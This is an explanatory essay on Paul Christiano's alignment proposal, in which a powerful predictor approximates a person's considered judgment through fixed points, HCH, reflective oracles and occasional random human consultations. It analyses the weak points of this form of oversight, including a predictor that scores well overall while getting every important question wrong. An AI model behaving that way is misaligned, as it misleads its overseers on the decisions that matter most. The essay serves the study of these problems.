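# Implementing considered judgment with a very powerful prediction algorithm

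## What the proposal is and what it assumes

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. In one family of proposals, the machine predicts what a particular person would tell it to do if that person had time to think the matter through, and then acts on the prediction. No designer writes a goal into the machine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked out a version of this in a mid-2010s blog post, *Implementing our considered judgment*.

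Christiano supposes that he has a very powerful prediction algorithm and asks how he could use it to build a smart machine that does what he wants. He first reduces this to the simpler problem of computing a function J that returns the right answer to any question. With J, he could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then carries out the answer.

It is far from clear what the right answer to most questions is, so Christiano offers a stand-in. Take the person whose wishes the machine should serve, hand them the question, and leave them alone with it for a few days. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also call J, which tells them at once what they would have concluded about any other question had they spent the same days on that one. Whatever they write down at the end is their considered judgment. (The definition refers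 to itself. Christiano makes sense of it as a fixed point, a J that the days of work leave unchanged.)

Nobody can spend days deliberating over every decision a machine makes, so the algorithm predicts the judgment a person would reach if they did. The person deliberates on only a small, randomly chosen share of the decisions, and the algorithm uses those as examples to predict the rest.

Christiano would settle for a very good answer from J, even if it isn't perfect, because a machine much more productive than any combination of humans could take on designing a still better successor. J therefore has to be right about how to build the next machine, but can be mediocre about much else. That design question matters a lot, because the successor may carry forward any mistake that nobody caught.

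### Date and setting

The post probably dates from the mid-2010s. The copy in the archive of Arbital, an explanatory wiki, is undated, but Christiano lists it as one of 41 posts in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index he last edited on 2 February 2016. The index's date doesn't prove when any single post was written. He ran the blog on Medium, a publishing site, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The post is older than *Humans Consulting HCH*, which gave the same idea its better-known form and linked back to this post.

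Christiano's concern in those years with what he called the steering problem helps explain why he wrote the proposal. The problem is how to build a useful and well-behaved machine from a given human-level ability. He discussed it in *Recent AI safety work*, a roundup of his posts that does not include this one, and ranked three abilities from easiest to hardest to start from: answering questions in natural language, answering precise questions, and predicting sequences. The considered-judgment proposal starts from the last of these.

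The other concern was the burden of human oversight. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) summarizes Christiano's grant project, "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He argued that having a human sign off on each decision keeps an AI system under control, but becomes more limiting and expensive as the system grows more capable. He proposed to study a middle course in which the system does what the operator would have done if involved. Deliberation adds to the burden, since, as Christiano told Kumar, a person might need several hours to evaluate a decision that a machine made in one second. A predictor that could supply the result of those hours without anyone spending them would remove most of this burden.

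### What a predictor does

A predictor, in Christiano's sense, takes a sequence of observations and outputs a guess at the next one. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of 0s and 1s. As observations arrive, the predictor discards the sequences that disagree with them and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get the posterior. Christiano writes Predict(x[:n]) for the output after n observations, and defines it as a sample from the posterior distribution of the next item, x[n], given x[0] to x[n−1].

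In a toy example, someone answers invitations with yes (1) or no (0). The predictor's prior assigns probability one half to each of two patterns: a sociable person who accepts 90% of invitations, and a homebody who accepts 20%.

- Before any answer arrives, the chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- The person declines. A homebody declines 80% of the time and a sociable person 10%, so the homebody pattern is now eight times as likely as the other. The chance that the next answer is yes falls to 1/9 × 0.9 + 8/9 × 0.2, or about 0.28.
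- The person declines again. The odds are now 64 to 1 for the homebody, and the chance of a yes is about 0.21.

Predict draws its answer at random according to the predicted probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.21, it outputs "yes" in about 21 runs out of 100, rather than outputting the number 0.21 or always answering "no" because "no" is likelier. Its samples therefore vary as the person's own answers might have, and they include the person's lapses. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person would end their days of work with something reckless, a perfect predictor outputs something reckless about once in a thousand runs.

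In the proposal, the sequence is a log, L, of questions and the person's answers. If the log ends with a new question, the next item Predict outputs is an answer. Christiano describes the prior as approximate and implicit, unlike the earlier list of two patterns, which anyone could write out.

The machine also doesn't need to contain a working copy of the person. A reader of *Recent AI safety work* thought that a related design, the approval-directed agent, must be a near-perfect simulation of a person, because it picks the actions that its overseer would approve of. Someone replied in the same discussion that such an agent simulates a person no more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe, since each predicts the part relevant to it as well as it can.

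### The assumptions

The largest assumption is that Predict predicts very well. Christiano assumes this deliberately, to reach a strong conclusion first and deal with mediocre predictors afterwards. Predict has to output, in one go, what a person would produce after several days of work with help. If the person would have found a proof in that time, Predict has to output that proof, and it is hard to see how Predict could do so reliably without being able to do mathematics. The finished machine's intelligence comes from Predict, and the person supplies the judgment about what to do with it.

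Christiano also assumes that Predict can make reasonable predictions about itself. This is necessary because Predict is part of the physical world it predicts and, more importantly, because the person consults J while working. J is just Predict applied to the log and a question, so the person's answers depend partly on Predict's own outputs. Self-prediction raises a worry about paradox. If Predict is asked which bit it will not output, any definite answer is wrong. Christiano answers that Predict would output a uniform distribution, which is consistent. If Predict outputs 1 with probability p, then the bit it does not output is 1 with probability 1 − p. A correct forecast needs p = 1 − p, so p is one half. He grants that a formal treatment takes some work, but sees no intrinsic problem with the self-reference.

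The proposal also assumes a source of randomness that Predict cannot foresee. The procedure decides at random when the real person steps in. If Predict could tell beforehand which questions would go to the person, good answers to those questions would be poor evidence that it would answer the others well. Christiano calls this assumption very mild and suggests that Predict's self-predictions could themselves generate pseudorandomness. The contrary bit in the last paragraph shows roughly how, since Predict can do no better than even odds at guessing it.

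Finally, the person has to stay available. Each time the machine needs an answer, there is a 1% chance that it requests the person's help (a consultation). Otherwise it predicts what they would have said. Christiano considers this a mild burden, and it is mild compared with answering every question, but each consultation takes days. A machine that put 1,000 questions to J would trigger about ten consultations, which at three days each would take a month of the person's time. He mentions that similar tricks can reduce the burden further. Lowering the consultation rate would do so, but it would also leave fewer fresh examples in the log.

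### Why predict answers instead of writing down values

The more familiar plan is to write down what the person values and have the machine pursue it. Decision theory represents these values as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible world according to how good it is. The machine picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)], where w is the world that results.

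In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says he thinks his preferences can probably be expressed as a utility function, but that the function is unlikely to have a simple specification, and that he doesn't know one even if it exists. He therefore defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. Philosophers call this approach indirect normativity, because it specifies a procedure for finding out what is good instead of specifying what is good directly. Christiano had already tried to formalize it in 2012.

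Christiano then has the reflection judge actions instead of worlds. Nobody has fully settled how to interpret "do(a)" in the formula above, or which probabilities to assign to possible worlds. If the person reflects directly on how good an action is, they can work out those questions along the way, and the designer need not commit to answers in advance. Actions are also easier to judge. A possible world is vast, and Christiano suspects that people might have to become very different from what they are today to evaluate one.

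A fair objection is that judging an action requires understanding its consequences, and a few days of reflection may not be enough for that. Christiano replies that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the person would approve of an action because of some obscure benefit, but the AI can't predict that approval, the benefit won't affect what the AI does. This seems right, but it means that the reflection must improve as the AI becomes more capable, so a process good enough for today's decisions may not be good enough for those of a much more capable system.

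Christiano returned to the comparison in *Abstract approval-direction*, where the machine picks the action its operator would rate most highly upon reflection. One could object that this only moves the hard problems from defining "value" to defining "upon reflection". The considered-judgment post is largely an attempt to answer this objection by replacing the vague phrase with a procedure that specifies the days, the computer and the function J.

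The terms "considered judgment" and "reflective equilibrium" predate the proposal and come from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls was responding to the worry that the moral judgments people happen to hold show "irregularities and distortions". His method starts with considered judgments, which are those people make in circumstances fit for moral deliberation. One then looks for general principles that accommodate these judgments, and adjusts both until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium.

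Christiano uses both terms differently. Rawls's process starts from considered judgments, while Christiano's produces them. Christiano's considered judgments can answer any kind of question, including how best to get to the moon and whether white wins a game of chess. His equilibrium is between a person and their own answers, and it holds when further reflection with access to J doesn't change those answers. The person need not have found any general principles.

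### Prediction, answer and value

The proposal does not distinguish between the answer that Predict outputs, the answer the person would actually have given, and what the person values, although these can differ.

Suppose a farmer's machine has to decide whether to sell a field, and J returns "sell". If the farmer would actually have written "keep it" after three days of considering the question, J's answer is a misprediction, meaning that it differs from the real one. Even if J correctly predicts that he would have written "sell", he might have done so only because he came across a persuasive but false argument about taxes. He would then lose a field that, by his own standards, he should have kept.

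These failures need different remedies. A consultation can reveal a misprediction, because the real answer can be compared with the predicted one, but it can't reveal the farmer's mistake about taxes, because the real answer contains that mistake. Similarly, a better predictor brings J closer to what he would say but doesn't improve what he would say.

In the project summary that Kumar reproduces, Christiano wanted to ensure that AI systems do no harm by incorrectly predicting their operator. He also wanted the operator to be able to give meaningful oversight in domains too complex to reason about unaided. To help with this complexity, he would give the operator access to J, which is meant to reflect the operator's considered judgment. The operator could, for example, ask J whether an argument about tax holds up, but this helps only if the operator thinks to ask and J's answer is sound. Christiano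 concludes that one can implement such a J given a sufficiently powerful predictor, and that a machine that acts on J is almost as good as one that acts optimally if one trusts the definition of considered judgment.

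## Considered judgment defined as a fixed point

Whether to trust the definition of considered judgment depends on what it picks out, which isn't obvious because the definition refers to itself. At least one fixed point always exists, but there may be many, and a fixed point can be worthless.

### The definition step by step

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano picks a particular computer and defines questions and answers as files on it of at most one gigabyte each. A gigabyte holds roughly a thousand books of plain text, so a question can include a lot of background.

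J is a black box that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. For now, J can be any such function, even one that always answers "42". R is the process in which a person starts with a question file, Q, works for days with J at hand, and writes an answer file, A. Christiano calls this answer R[Q, J] because it depends on both the question and J.

The answer also depends on the person and their surroundings, but Christiano holds those fixed. He imagines replaying the same days for every question, changing only Q and J.

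Running the process on every possible question gives a new function, R[J]. If J answers "42" to everything, R[J] is roughly what the person would conclude without help. Applying R again gives what they would conclude if they could look up those unaided conclusions. Christiano regards R[J] as an improved version of J because the person can call J as often as they like before answering, though this is true only if they use J sensibly.

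J reflects the person's considered judgment when J = R[J]. This means that for every question Q, J returns what the person would write about Q after days of work with access to J.

If J is available, anyone can check it on a single question Q by finding R[Q, J], which takes the person a few days. Checking it on every question is hopeless, because a gigabyte is 8 billion bits and so there are more than 2^8,000,000,000 possible questions.

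### Why a solution exists

Christiano argues in one sentence that a fixed point exists. He allows J to randomize its answers and applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. In finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and it is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The simplest case is the interval from 0 to 1. The graph of a continuous function from this interval to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the output equals the input.

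To apply the theorem to J, we can represent J as a table with a row for every question and a column for every answer. Each entry is the probability that J gives that answer to that question. The table is enormous but finite, because there are finitely many files. The set of possible tables is compact, since every entry lies between 0 and 1 inclusive and every row adds up to 1. The set is also convex, since averaging two such tables entry by entry gives another one.

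R also has to be continuous, which means that a slight change in J's probabilities changes the person's answer probabilities only slightly. Suppose the person makes at most B calls to J. Each way the days might go involves a particular series of calls and replies, and the probability of those replies is a product of at most B entries from the table. The probability that the person writes answer A is the sum of these products over all the ways the days could end in A, each weighted by the probability of any chance events outside J. This sum is a polynomial in the table's entries, so it is continuous. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same expansion for computer programs that consult a random black box. The expansion requires the replies to separate calls to be independent, even when the question is the same.

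Without the limit on calls, a fixed point might not exist. Suppose someone facing a yes-or-no question keeps calling J on that question until it returns "yes", and then writes "no". If J never returns "yes", they write "yes". Let p be the probability that J returns "yes" on any one call. If p is above zero, J eventually returns "yes", so the person certainly writes "no", and a fixed point would require p to be zero. If p is zero, the person certainly writes "yes", and a fixed point would require p to be one. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no fixed point.

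If the person stops after n calls, they write "yes" with probability (1 − p)^n, and the equation p = (1 − p)^n has a solution, which is about 0.38 for two calls and about 0.005 for a thousand. A person can make only finitely many calls in a few days at a real computer, so Christiano's version avoids the case where no solution exists.

### Contrarians and copiers

The farmer deciding whether to sell a field might ask J whether to sell, then write down the opposite of its answer.

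If J can give only definite answers, it can't reflect this man's judgment, because he writes "keep" when J returns "sell" and "sell" when J returns "keep". Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the definite functions are isolated points, so the set is not convex. Randomizing J adds the points between them. If p is the probability that J returns "sell", a fixed point needs p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2, as with the bit that Predict will not output. This solution is unique but useless, because it leaves the decision about the field to a coin toss.

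Now suppose that he is lazy instead and copies whatever J returns. If J returns "sell" with probability p, he also writes "sell" with probability p, so the condition for a fixed point is p = p, which every value satisfies. A J that always returns "sell" reflects his considered judgment, as does one that always returns "keep", and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. A fixed point can therefore exist without being unique or reflecting good judgment.

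Few people would behave like either farmer, and if the one who copies J did a little thinking of his own, the answer could be unique. Suppose he copies J nine times out of ten and otherwise thinks for himself, in which case he decides to sell with probability 0.8. Then p = 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.8, and the only solution is p = 0.8. This is the same as his unaided judgment, so J hasn't made him any wiser.

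Checking J against itself is a poor substitute for this. If the farmer calls J three times and takes the majority, the condition becomes p = 3p² − 2p³, which has three solutions (0, 1/2 and 1) instead of infinitely many. These still include "always sell" and "always keep", because the vote adds no information about the field.

Brouwer's theorem also gives no method for finding a solution. Applying R repeatedly to an initial J may never reach one. With the contrarian farmer, a J that returns "sell" with probability 0.9 becomes one that returns it with probability 0.1, then 0.9 again, and so on forever.

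### What the definition can do

Christiano is optimistic about considered judgment because he thinks that at least one good strategy for using J exists and that people can find it. Chess is his clearest example.

Suppose the question is whether white wins from a given position, with white to move. The person lists white's legal moves and calls J on each resulting position. If white wins from any of them, the answer is yes. When it is black's turn, the answer is yes only if white wins after every black reply. If the position is checkmate, the person reads the result off the board.

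This procedure can give perfect answers even though nobody looks more than one move ahead. In any fixed point, J is right about checkmate positions, because the person answers those without its help. J is then right about positions one move from the end, because the person relies only on correct answers. The same argument extends back to the opening position. It assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the game always moves toward an end.

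A person can also use J to search through far more options than anyone could read. They split the options in two, call J to find the best in each half, and compare the two winners. The split can be mechanical, such as by first letter, or based on the subject. For example, Christiano suggests dividing proposals for reaching the moon by their energy source. There are 2^1000 possible proposals that are 1,000 bits long, but halving them 1,000 times leaves only one, and each question along the way involves only two searches and a comparison. So the person can find the best option if they can reliably tell which of two options is better. They can search the same way for flaws in an argument, or for better ways to search.

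In one shortcut, the person searches for the best option, then asks J the original question, "What is the best option?", and switches to J's answer if it is better. Let q be the probability that their own search finds the best option, and p the probability that J returns it. If the person compares reliably, they end up with the best option with probability q + (1 − q)p. At a fixed point this equals p, so q(1 − p) = 0. If q is above zero, even one in a billion, then p must be 1, and J always returns the best option. If q is zero, any p satisfies the equation, as with the copier. Christiano calls this approach dangerous. The same condition could favor an answer that only looks best to the person comparing.

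Long computations work much like chess. To find the result of a computation, the person advances it by one step and calls J on what remains. The question file stores the intermediate state, so this method works for any computation that finishes and needs at most a gigabyte of memory, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe.

Most questions don't break down so neatly. For those, Christiano would have the person ask J which approach to take, which considerations they have overlooked, which experiments are worth running, or what could be wrong with the current plan. He expects that someone using this method to work out which physical theory best explains our observations could do as well as contemporary physics, which would mean that considered judgment includes many discoveries the person hasn't made yet.

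This is much more speculative than the chess case. Physics has no equivalent of checkmate, a point at which everyone can see the right answer, so induction does not guarantee the result. The result also depends on people knowing which questions to ask about method, which a four-year-old would not know.

J can't supply missing facts either. Christiano's example is the exact weight of Mars, which the person can't work out without the relevant measurements. He doubts that this matters much for a machine that uses J to decide what to do, since the right answer may be to run an experiment.

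### Loops

The chess argument fails if the game can return to an earlier position. Suppose that in position X, White's only alternative to losing is a rook move that leads to position Y. In Y, Black's only alternative to losing is a rook move that leads back to X, so the game should be a draw.

A person who ignores repetition will say that white wins from X if white wins from Y. They will also say the converse, since black's only other moves lose. If J returns "white wins" for both positions, the person will reach the same answers, and likewise if J returns "white doesn't win" for both. If the person calls J once on the position after the shuffle and copies the reply, any probability of "white wins" is also consistent, as long as it is the same for X and Y. The person is copying J without noticing, even though each step of their reasoning looks sound.

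A computation that never finishes causes the same problem. With at most a gigabyte of memory, it has finitely many possible states, so if it is deterministic, it must eventually repeat one. The answer to the question about its result then depends on itself, so any result is consistent.

A countdown solves both problems. The person can ask whether white wins within 300 moves, then within 299, and so on. If the count reaches zero without checkmate, the answer is no, and this answer passes back up to the original question. Christiano notes that drawn games need this kind of care and that it is not hard to provide. It is harder to provide for less orderly questions, because the person may not notice that a chain of questions about tax, land prices and interest rates has returned to where it started.

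### HCH as a tree of questions

The contrast between questions that end and questions that loop is easier to see in HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. At the time, Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

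One can draw HCH as a tree, with the original question at the top and sub-questions branching off below. The research organization Ought gives an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Someone who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, and then asks for the sum of these and 5,019, which is 1,761,669. A separate copy of the person handles each sub-question and can ask sub-questions of its own.

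A question is called well-founded if every branch of its tree ends with someone who answers without asking anything further. Such a tree has only one answer, or one set of answer probabilities if people answer partly at random. Suppose each question has a numerical rank, and a person working on it asks only about questions of lower rank. Answers at rank zero don't depend on J, so they are the same in every fixed point. Answers at rank one depend only on those at rank zero, so they are also the same in every fixed point, and the same argument applies to each higher rank.

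In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless tower of Hughs in which nobody does any work. This is the copier again. The tower never produces an answer, even though any answer would satisfy the equation J = R[J]. Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer the questions he can, divide the others, and pass along the chain of questions so far so that later copies can spot a cycle.

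Ought's remedy is to give the person at the top a limited budget of calls, part of which they allot to each sub-question. Each call uses up some of the budget, so the tree must be finite. However, somebody may run out of calls and have to guess, so the answer depends on the size of the budget. HCH is the limiting case, where calls are unlimited.

A person with a tree can still solve very long problems without risking a loop. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves this for problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps, such as 2^100 steps for an input of 100 characters. To find out what the computer is doing at step i, the person asks what it was doing at step i − 1 and which symbols were next to its reading head, then applies the computer's rule once. Other copies look up individual symbols on request, so nobody needs to see the whole memory. The step number shrinks with each question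 until it reaches zero, where the person reads the answer from the original input. According to the same post, a machine that simply imitates one person can solve only problems that take polynomially many steps.

Kennaway also objected that if Hugh only asks smaller questions, he gets the answer he would have reached alone, just faster. This is fair for a problem that Hugh could finish in his lifetime, but a tree can contain far more work than that. In the same discussion, the commenter cousin_it proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass around references to material without reading it all. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less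 optimistic. cousin_it doubted it because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

Considered judgment as Christiano defines it doesn't have to be a tree, because the person may ask J anything, including the question they started with. When cousin_it raised the possibility of strange fixed points, Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if the questions aren't well-founded. He said that if one of these is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method happening to find the right one. In the earlier post, he relied mainly on careful scrutiny to keep out harmful solutions, and planned to fall back on well-founded questions if scrutiny couldn't be made good enough.

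### Reflective oracles

The proposal assumes that Predict can predict itself, and *Reflective Oracles*, which Christiano co-wrote, supplies much of the formal treatment that this needs.

One program can't always predict another by running it. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, if program A runs program B to predict it while B runs A, neither ever finishes. Unlimited computing power doesn't help. They illustrate the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and can foresee each other's moves, no pair of moves is consistent, because the loser would always have chosen differently.

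Their solution is a reflective oracle, a black box that any program can call to check whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The program being checked may itself call the oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program's probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then return 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

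- If 1 − x is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, another contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that every reflective oracle has to answer this program with a fair coin toss, which was also the result in the contrarian farmer example.

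The proof that reflective oracles exist resembles the argument for J but needs more than Brouwer's theorem. There are infinitely many programs, so the table of probabilities is infinite. The oracle's odds can also take any value when there is a tie, so one table can lead to many permissible new ones. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a map to send a point to a set of points.

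A program can turn the oracle's yes-or-no answers into a prediction. Wyeth and colleagues describe a binary search in which the program asks whether a probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions narrow the probability down to within about one in a million. With enough further questions, the program can draw an answer with the correct odds, as Predict is supposed to do. The oracle may answer at random when there is a tie, which prevents the paradox but also means the program can't always determine the probability exactly.

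A predictor also has to learn from what it observes. The standard idealized learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. It isn't computable, so it can't properly consider a world that contains a predictor like itself. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) defines a version that can reason about environments containing equally powerful reasoners, which Predict also needs to do.

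The solution may not be unique. If a program queries the oracle about itself and returns the same answer instead of the opposite, the oracle can answer yes with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the choice of oracle determines how programs play games against each other. The programs always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. But many games have several equilibria, and for each one there is an oracle that leads the programs to it.

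Nobody can simply build a reflective oracle, either. The original proof that they exist gave no way to construct one. Extending an earlier result, Wyeth and colleagues show that some are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the oracle's probabilities. But the program can't compute how close any particular estimate is.

Fallenstein and colleagues construct the oracle for a finite set of programs that ask only about one another and make a limited number of calls. They turn the programs into a game and take the oracle's probabilities from any Nash equilibrium. Christiano's setup is also finite, but it has more than 2^8,000,000,000 possible questions, so the game would be too large to write down. He therefore proposes searching for a fixed point by training a predictor on the person's answers.

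## Training the predictor on the person's own answers

During training, the machine answers its questions with Predict while the real person occasionally works through a question with J's help and adds the answer to the log. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes two versions of this procedure. The simpler one draws training questions at random, which is a serious flaw, and the other draws them from the kinds of questions J receives.

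### Training on random files

Christiano encodes the entries in the log, L, so that it is clear where each one ends, and Predict(L) then outputs a whole entry instead of a single bit. If L + Q is the log with the question Q added at the end, he defines

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

The person's answer always follows a question in the log, so J(Q) is a guess at their answer to Q.

Predict needs a long log before anyone relies on it. Christiano lets it make its early mistakes until it has a good model of the world and can predict the next entry as well as a human could. From then on, when the machine needs an answer to a question Q₀, it makes a single call to Predict 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it runs a consultation:

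1. The machine computes J(Q₀).
2. It generates a random question, Q.
3. The person works on Q for a few days, calling J as often as they like, and writes down R[Q, J].
4. The machine adds Q and R[Q, J] to the log.

The machine has a predicted answer to Q₀ from step 1. The person isn't working on Q₀, and the consultation only improves later predictions.

In step 3, each call to J is a single call to Predict and never triggers another consultation. If each call instead had a 1% chance of triggering one, a person who asked 99 sub-questions would trigger 0.99 more consultations on average. Those would trigger others, for an expected total of 100. With 100 sub-questions per consultation, the expected total would be infinite.

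The log also stays the same until the person finishes. If it changed halfway through, they would be consulting more than one J, and R[Q, J] would not refer to any single J.

Now suppose Predict is perfect, meaning its outputs have the same probabilities as the entries that actually follow. The entry after L + Q is always R[Q, J], so Predict(L + Q) has the same distribution as R[Q, J]. Predict(L + Q) is J(Q) by definition, so J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every Q, which is the fixed-point condition J = R[J].

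Nobody has to solve this equation directly. The person uses the current J in step 3, so Predict can only be right about their answers if it accounts for its own outputs. However, perfect prediction doesn't determine which fixed point the machine reaches, since a farmer who copies J will confirm whatever Predict outputs.

Christiano also suggests adding sensor readings to the log. Without them, Predict's guesses could still be reasonable, but they wouldn't account for recent events that affect the person's answer.

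### Why random files are the wrong questions

Real predictors make mistakes, and this scheme barely penalizes Predict for mistakes on meaningful questions, because nearly all random files are gibberish. Christiano points out that at least 99.999% of possible questions are meaningless, so a machine could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and still be useless, having got every meaningful one wrong.

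His figure is generous. The chance that 20 random bytes are all lowercase letters or spaces is (27/256)^20, or about one in 34 billion billion, and most such strings aren't English. At one consultation every few days, the log would almost certainly never contain a real question.

The person has a similar problem. J(Q) predicts what they would write if Q had come up as a random question. Christiano imagines someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds they spell out a sensible question about scientific method. That person could rightly conclude that the coins were rigged, and might spend the next few days wondering who did it. Christiano hopes people would still behave sensibly, but says this is hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. He links the difficulty to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised with an earlier definition of enlightened judgment.

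### Training on questions J receives

Christiano's solution is to have Predict generate the training questions as well as the answers. He puts a marker before each item in the log. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows. J becomes

J(Q) = Predict(L + [0] + Q).

The machine still makes a single call to Predict 99% of the time. A consultation now works as follows:

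1. The machine computes J(Q₀).
2. It samples a training question, Q = Predict(L + [1]).
3. The person works on Q and writes down R[Q, J]. Each time they ask J a sub-question Q′, it returns Predict(L + [0] + Q′).
4. The machine picks a question Q* at random from those that J answered in steps 1 and 3. Then it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it adds 0, Q and R[Q, J] to the log. On tails, it adds 1 and Q*.

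Suppose the farmer's machine is working out whether to sell the north field. In step 2, it samples the question "What will wheat cost next spring?" The farmer spends three days on this question and asks J how much grain is in storage and whether the harvest abroad was poor. On heads, the machine adds the wheat question and his answer to the log. On tails, it adds one of three questions, about the field, the storage or the harvest, without an answer.

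The question after a 1 is always one that J had to answer during a consultation. If Predict guesses these questions well, the ones it samples in step 2 will resemble them. The person then sees sensible questions and has no reason to suspect that the coins are rigged. The earlier argument for J = R[J] still holds, because R[Q, J] always follows 0 and Q.

The coin toss allows either marker to come next. The machine needs both Predict(L + [0] + Q) and Predict(L + [1]) from the same log L, and if the markers strictly alternated, one of these inputs would always be a log that could never occur. The drawback is that about half of all consultations add no answer to the log.

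Step 1 also matters because it puts the machine's own question in the pool from which Q* is drawn. Without it, the pool would contain only sub-questions, then sub-questions of those, and training could drift toward questions irrelevant to the machine's task.

### An illustration of how little training the important questions get

Suppose the person asks k = 99 sub-questions each time they answer a question. Each consultation then adds 100 questions to the pool, and only one is a top-level question, meaning one the machine needs answered in order to act. So top-level questions make up about 1% of training.

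Suppose 1% of the training questions are top-level questions. If Predict has an average error of 0.1% on training questions, all of its errors could fall on the top-level ones, and it would then be wrong about 0.1% / 1% = 10% of them.

The other questions can be very remote from the machine's decisions. If Q is a sub-question, the person calls J on sub-questions of Q, and one of those may become a later training question. The share of training questions d levels below the top is 0.01 × 0.99^d, so about half of them are at least 69 levels down.

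This assumes that every sub-question needs 99 more. If the person can answer sub-questions without calling J, the pool for a consultation about one contains only the machine's own question. The share of top-level questions then rises to about half, so it depends heavily on how people use J.

Christiano writes that Predict trains on exactly the distribution of questions that J has to answer, but this is true of the calls made during consultations, not of all calls to J. With 99 sub-questions per answer, 100 top-level questions lead to 100 ordinary calls to J and, on average, one consultation, which adds 99 more calls. Top-level questions therefore make up about half of the calls to J, compared with 1% of the questions in training.

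In his follow-up post, *Automated assistants* on Arbital, Christiano reserves half of the training for the command the user has just given and uses the other half for a guess at the commands that come up while someone works out how to execute one. With the same average error of 0.1%, Predict can now be wrong about at most 0.1% / 50% = 0.2% of top-level questions.

Sub-questions get less training in exchange, so their worst-case error rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 99 sub-answers is wrong rises from about 9% to 18%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the person can spot a bad sub-answer.

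The follow-up version also trains on real top-level questions, because sampled questions might contain flaws that distinguish them from real ones. Predict could then learn how people answer sampled questions without learning how they answer real ones.

### What predicting well guarantees

Even with a sensible mix of questions, a predictor can do well on average and still make bad errors. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, on Arbital, Christiano judges a predictor by comparing it with a class of alternatives, such as all the strategies that a living human could carry out. Under a batch guarantee, the predictor will do nearly as well as the best alternative on new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. The guarantee is of limited use for data collected after training, because the distribution will normally have changed.

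He prefers an online guarantee, under which the predictor's total score will be close to the best rival's on any sequence. The gap between the two scores is called regret. For prediction, regret can be as small as the logarithm of the number of rivals, because one can score every rival on each entry once it appears.

For example, suppose a predictor starts by giving equal weight to a million rivals and then updates the weights as evidence arrives. It assigns the whole sequence at least a millionth of the probability that the best rival assigns. A million is about 2^20, so the predictor's regret is at most about 20 bits, the same as it would get from giving even odds on 20 yes-or-no answers that the best rival predicted with certainty.

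Twenty such lapses in a log of a million entries are trivial unless they fall on the twenty decisions that mattered most. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total error.

Christiano describes an even worse case, in which Predict is far better than humans at forecasting some trivial detail that looks random to them. With enough of these forecasts, Predict could get every important question completely wrong and still match the best human overall, because its lead on the trivial forecasts would offset the errors.

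Christiano considers this behavior very unnatural, since a person working with Predict could easily outperform it by using ordinary judgment for the important decisions. One could therefore require Predict to do as well as simple modifications of itself, including a human who can consult it, but he calls this approach unsatisfying.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

People can also use rare random consultation to supervise machines more generally. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes three familiar arrangements: a system acts alone, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, where the system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do if it had asked.

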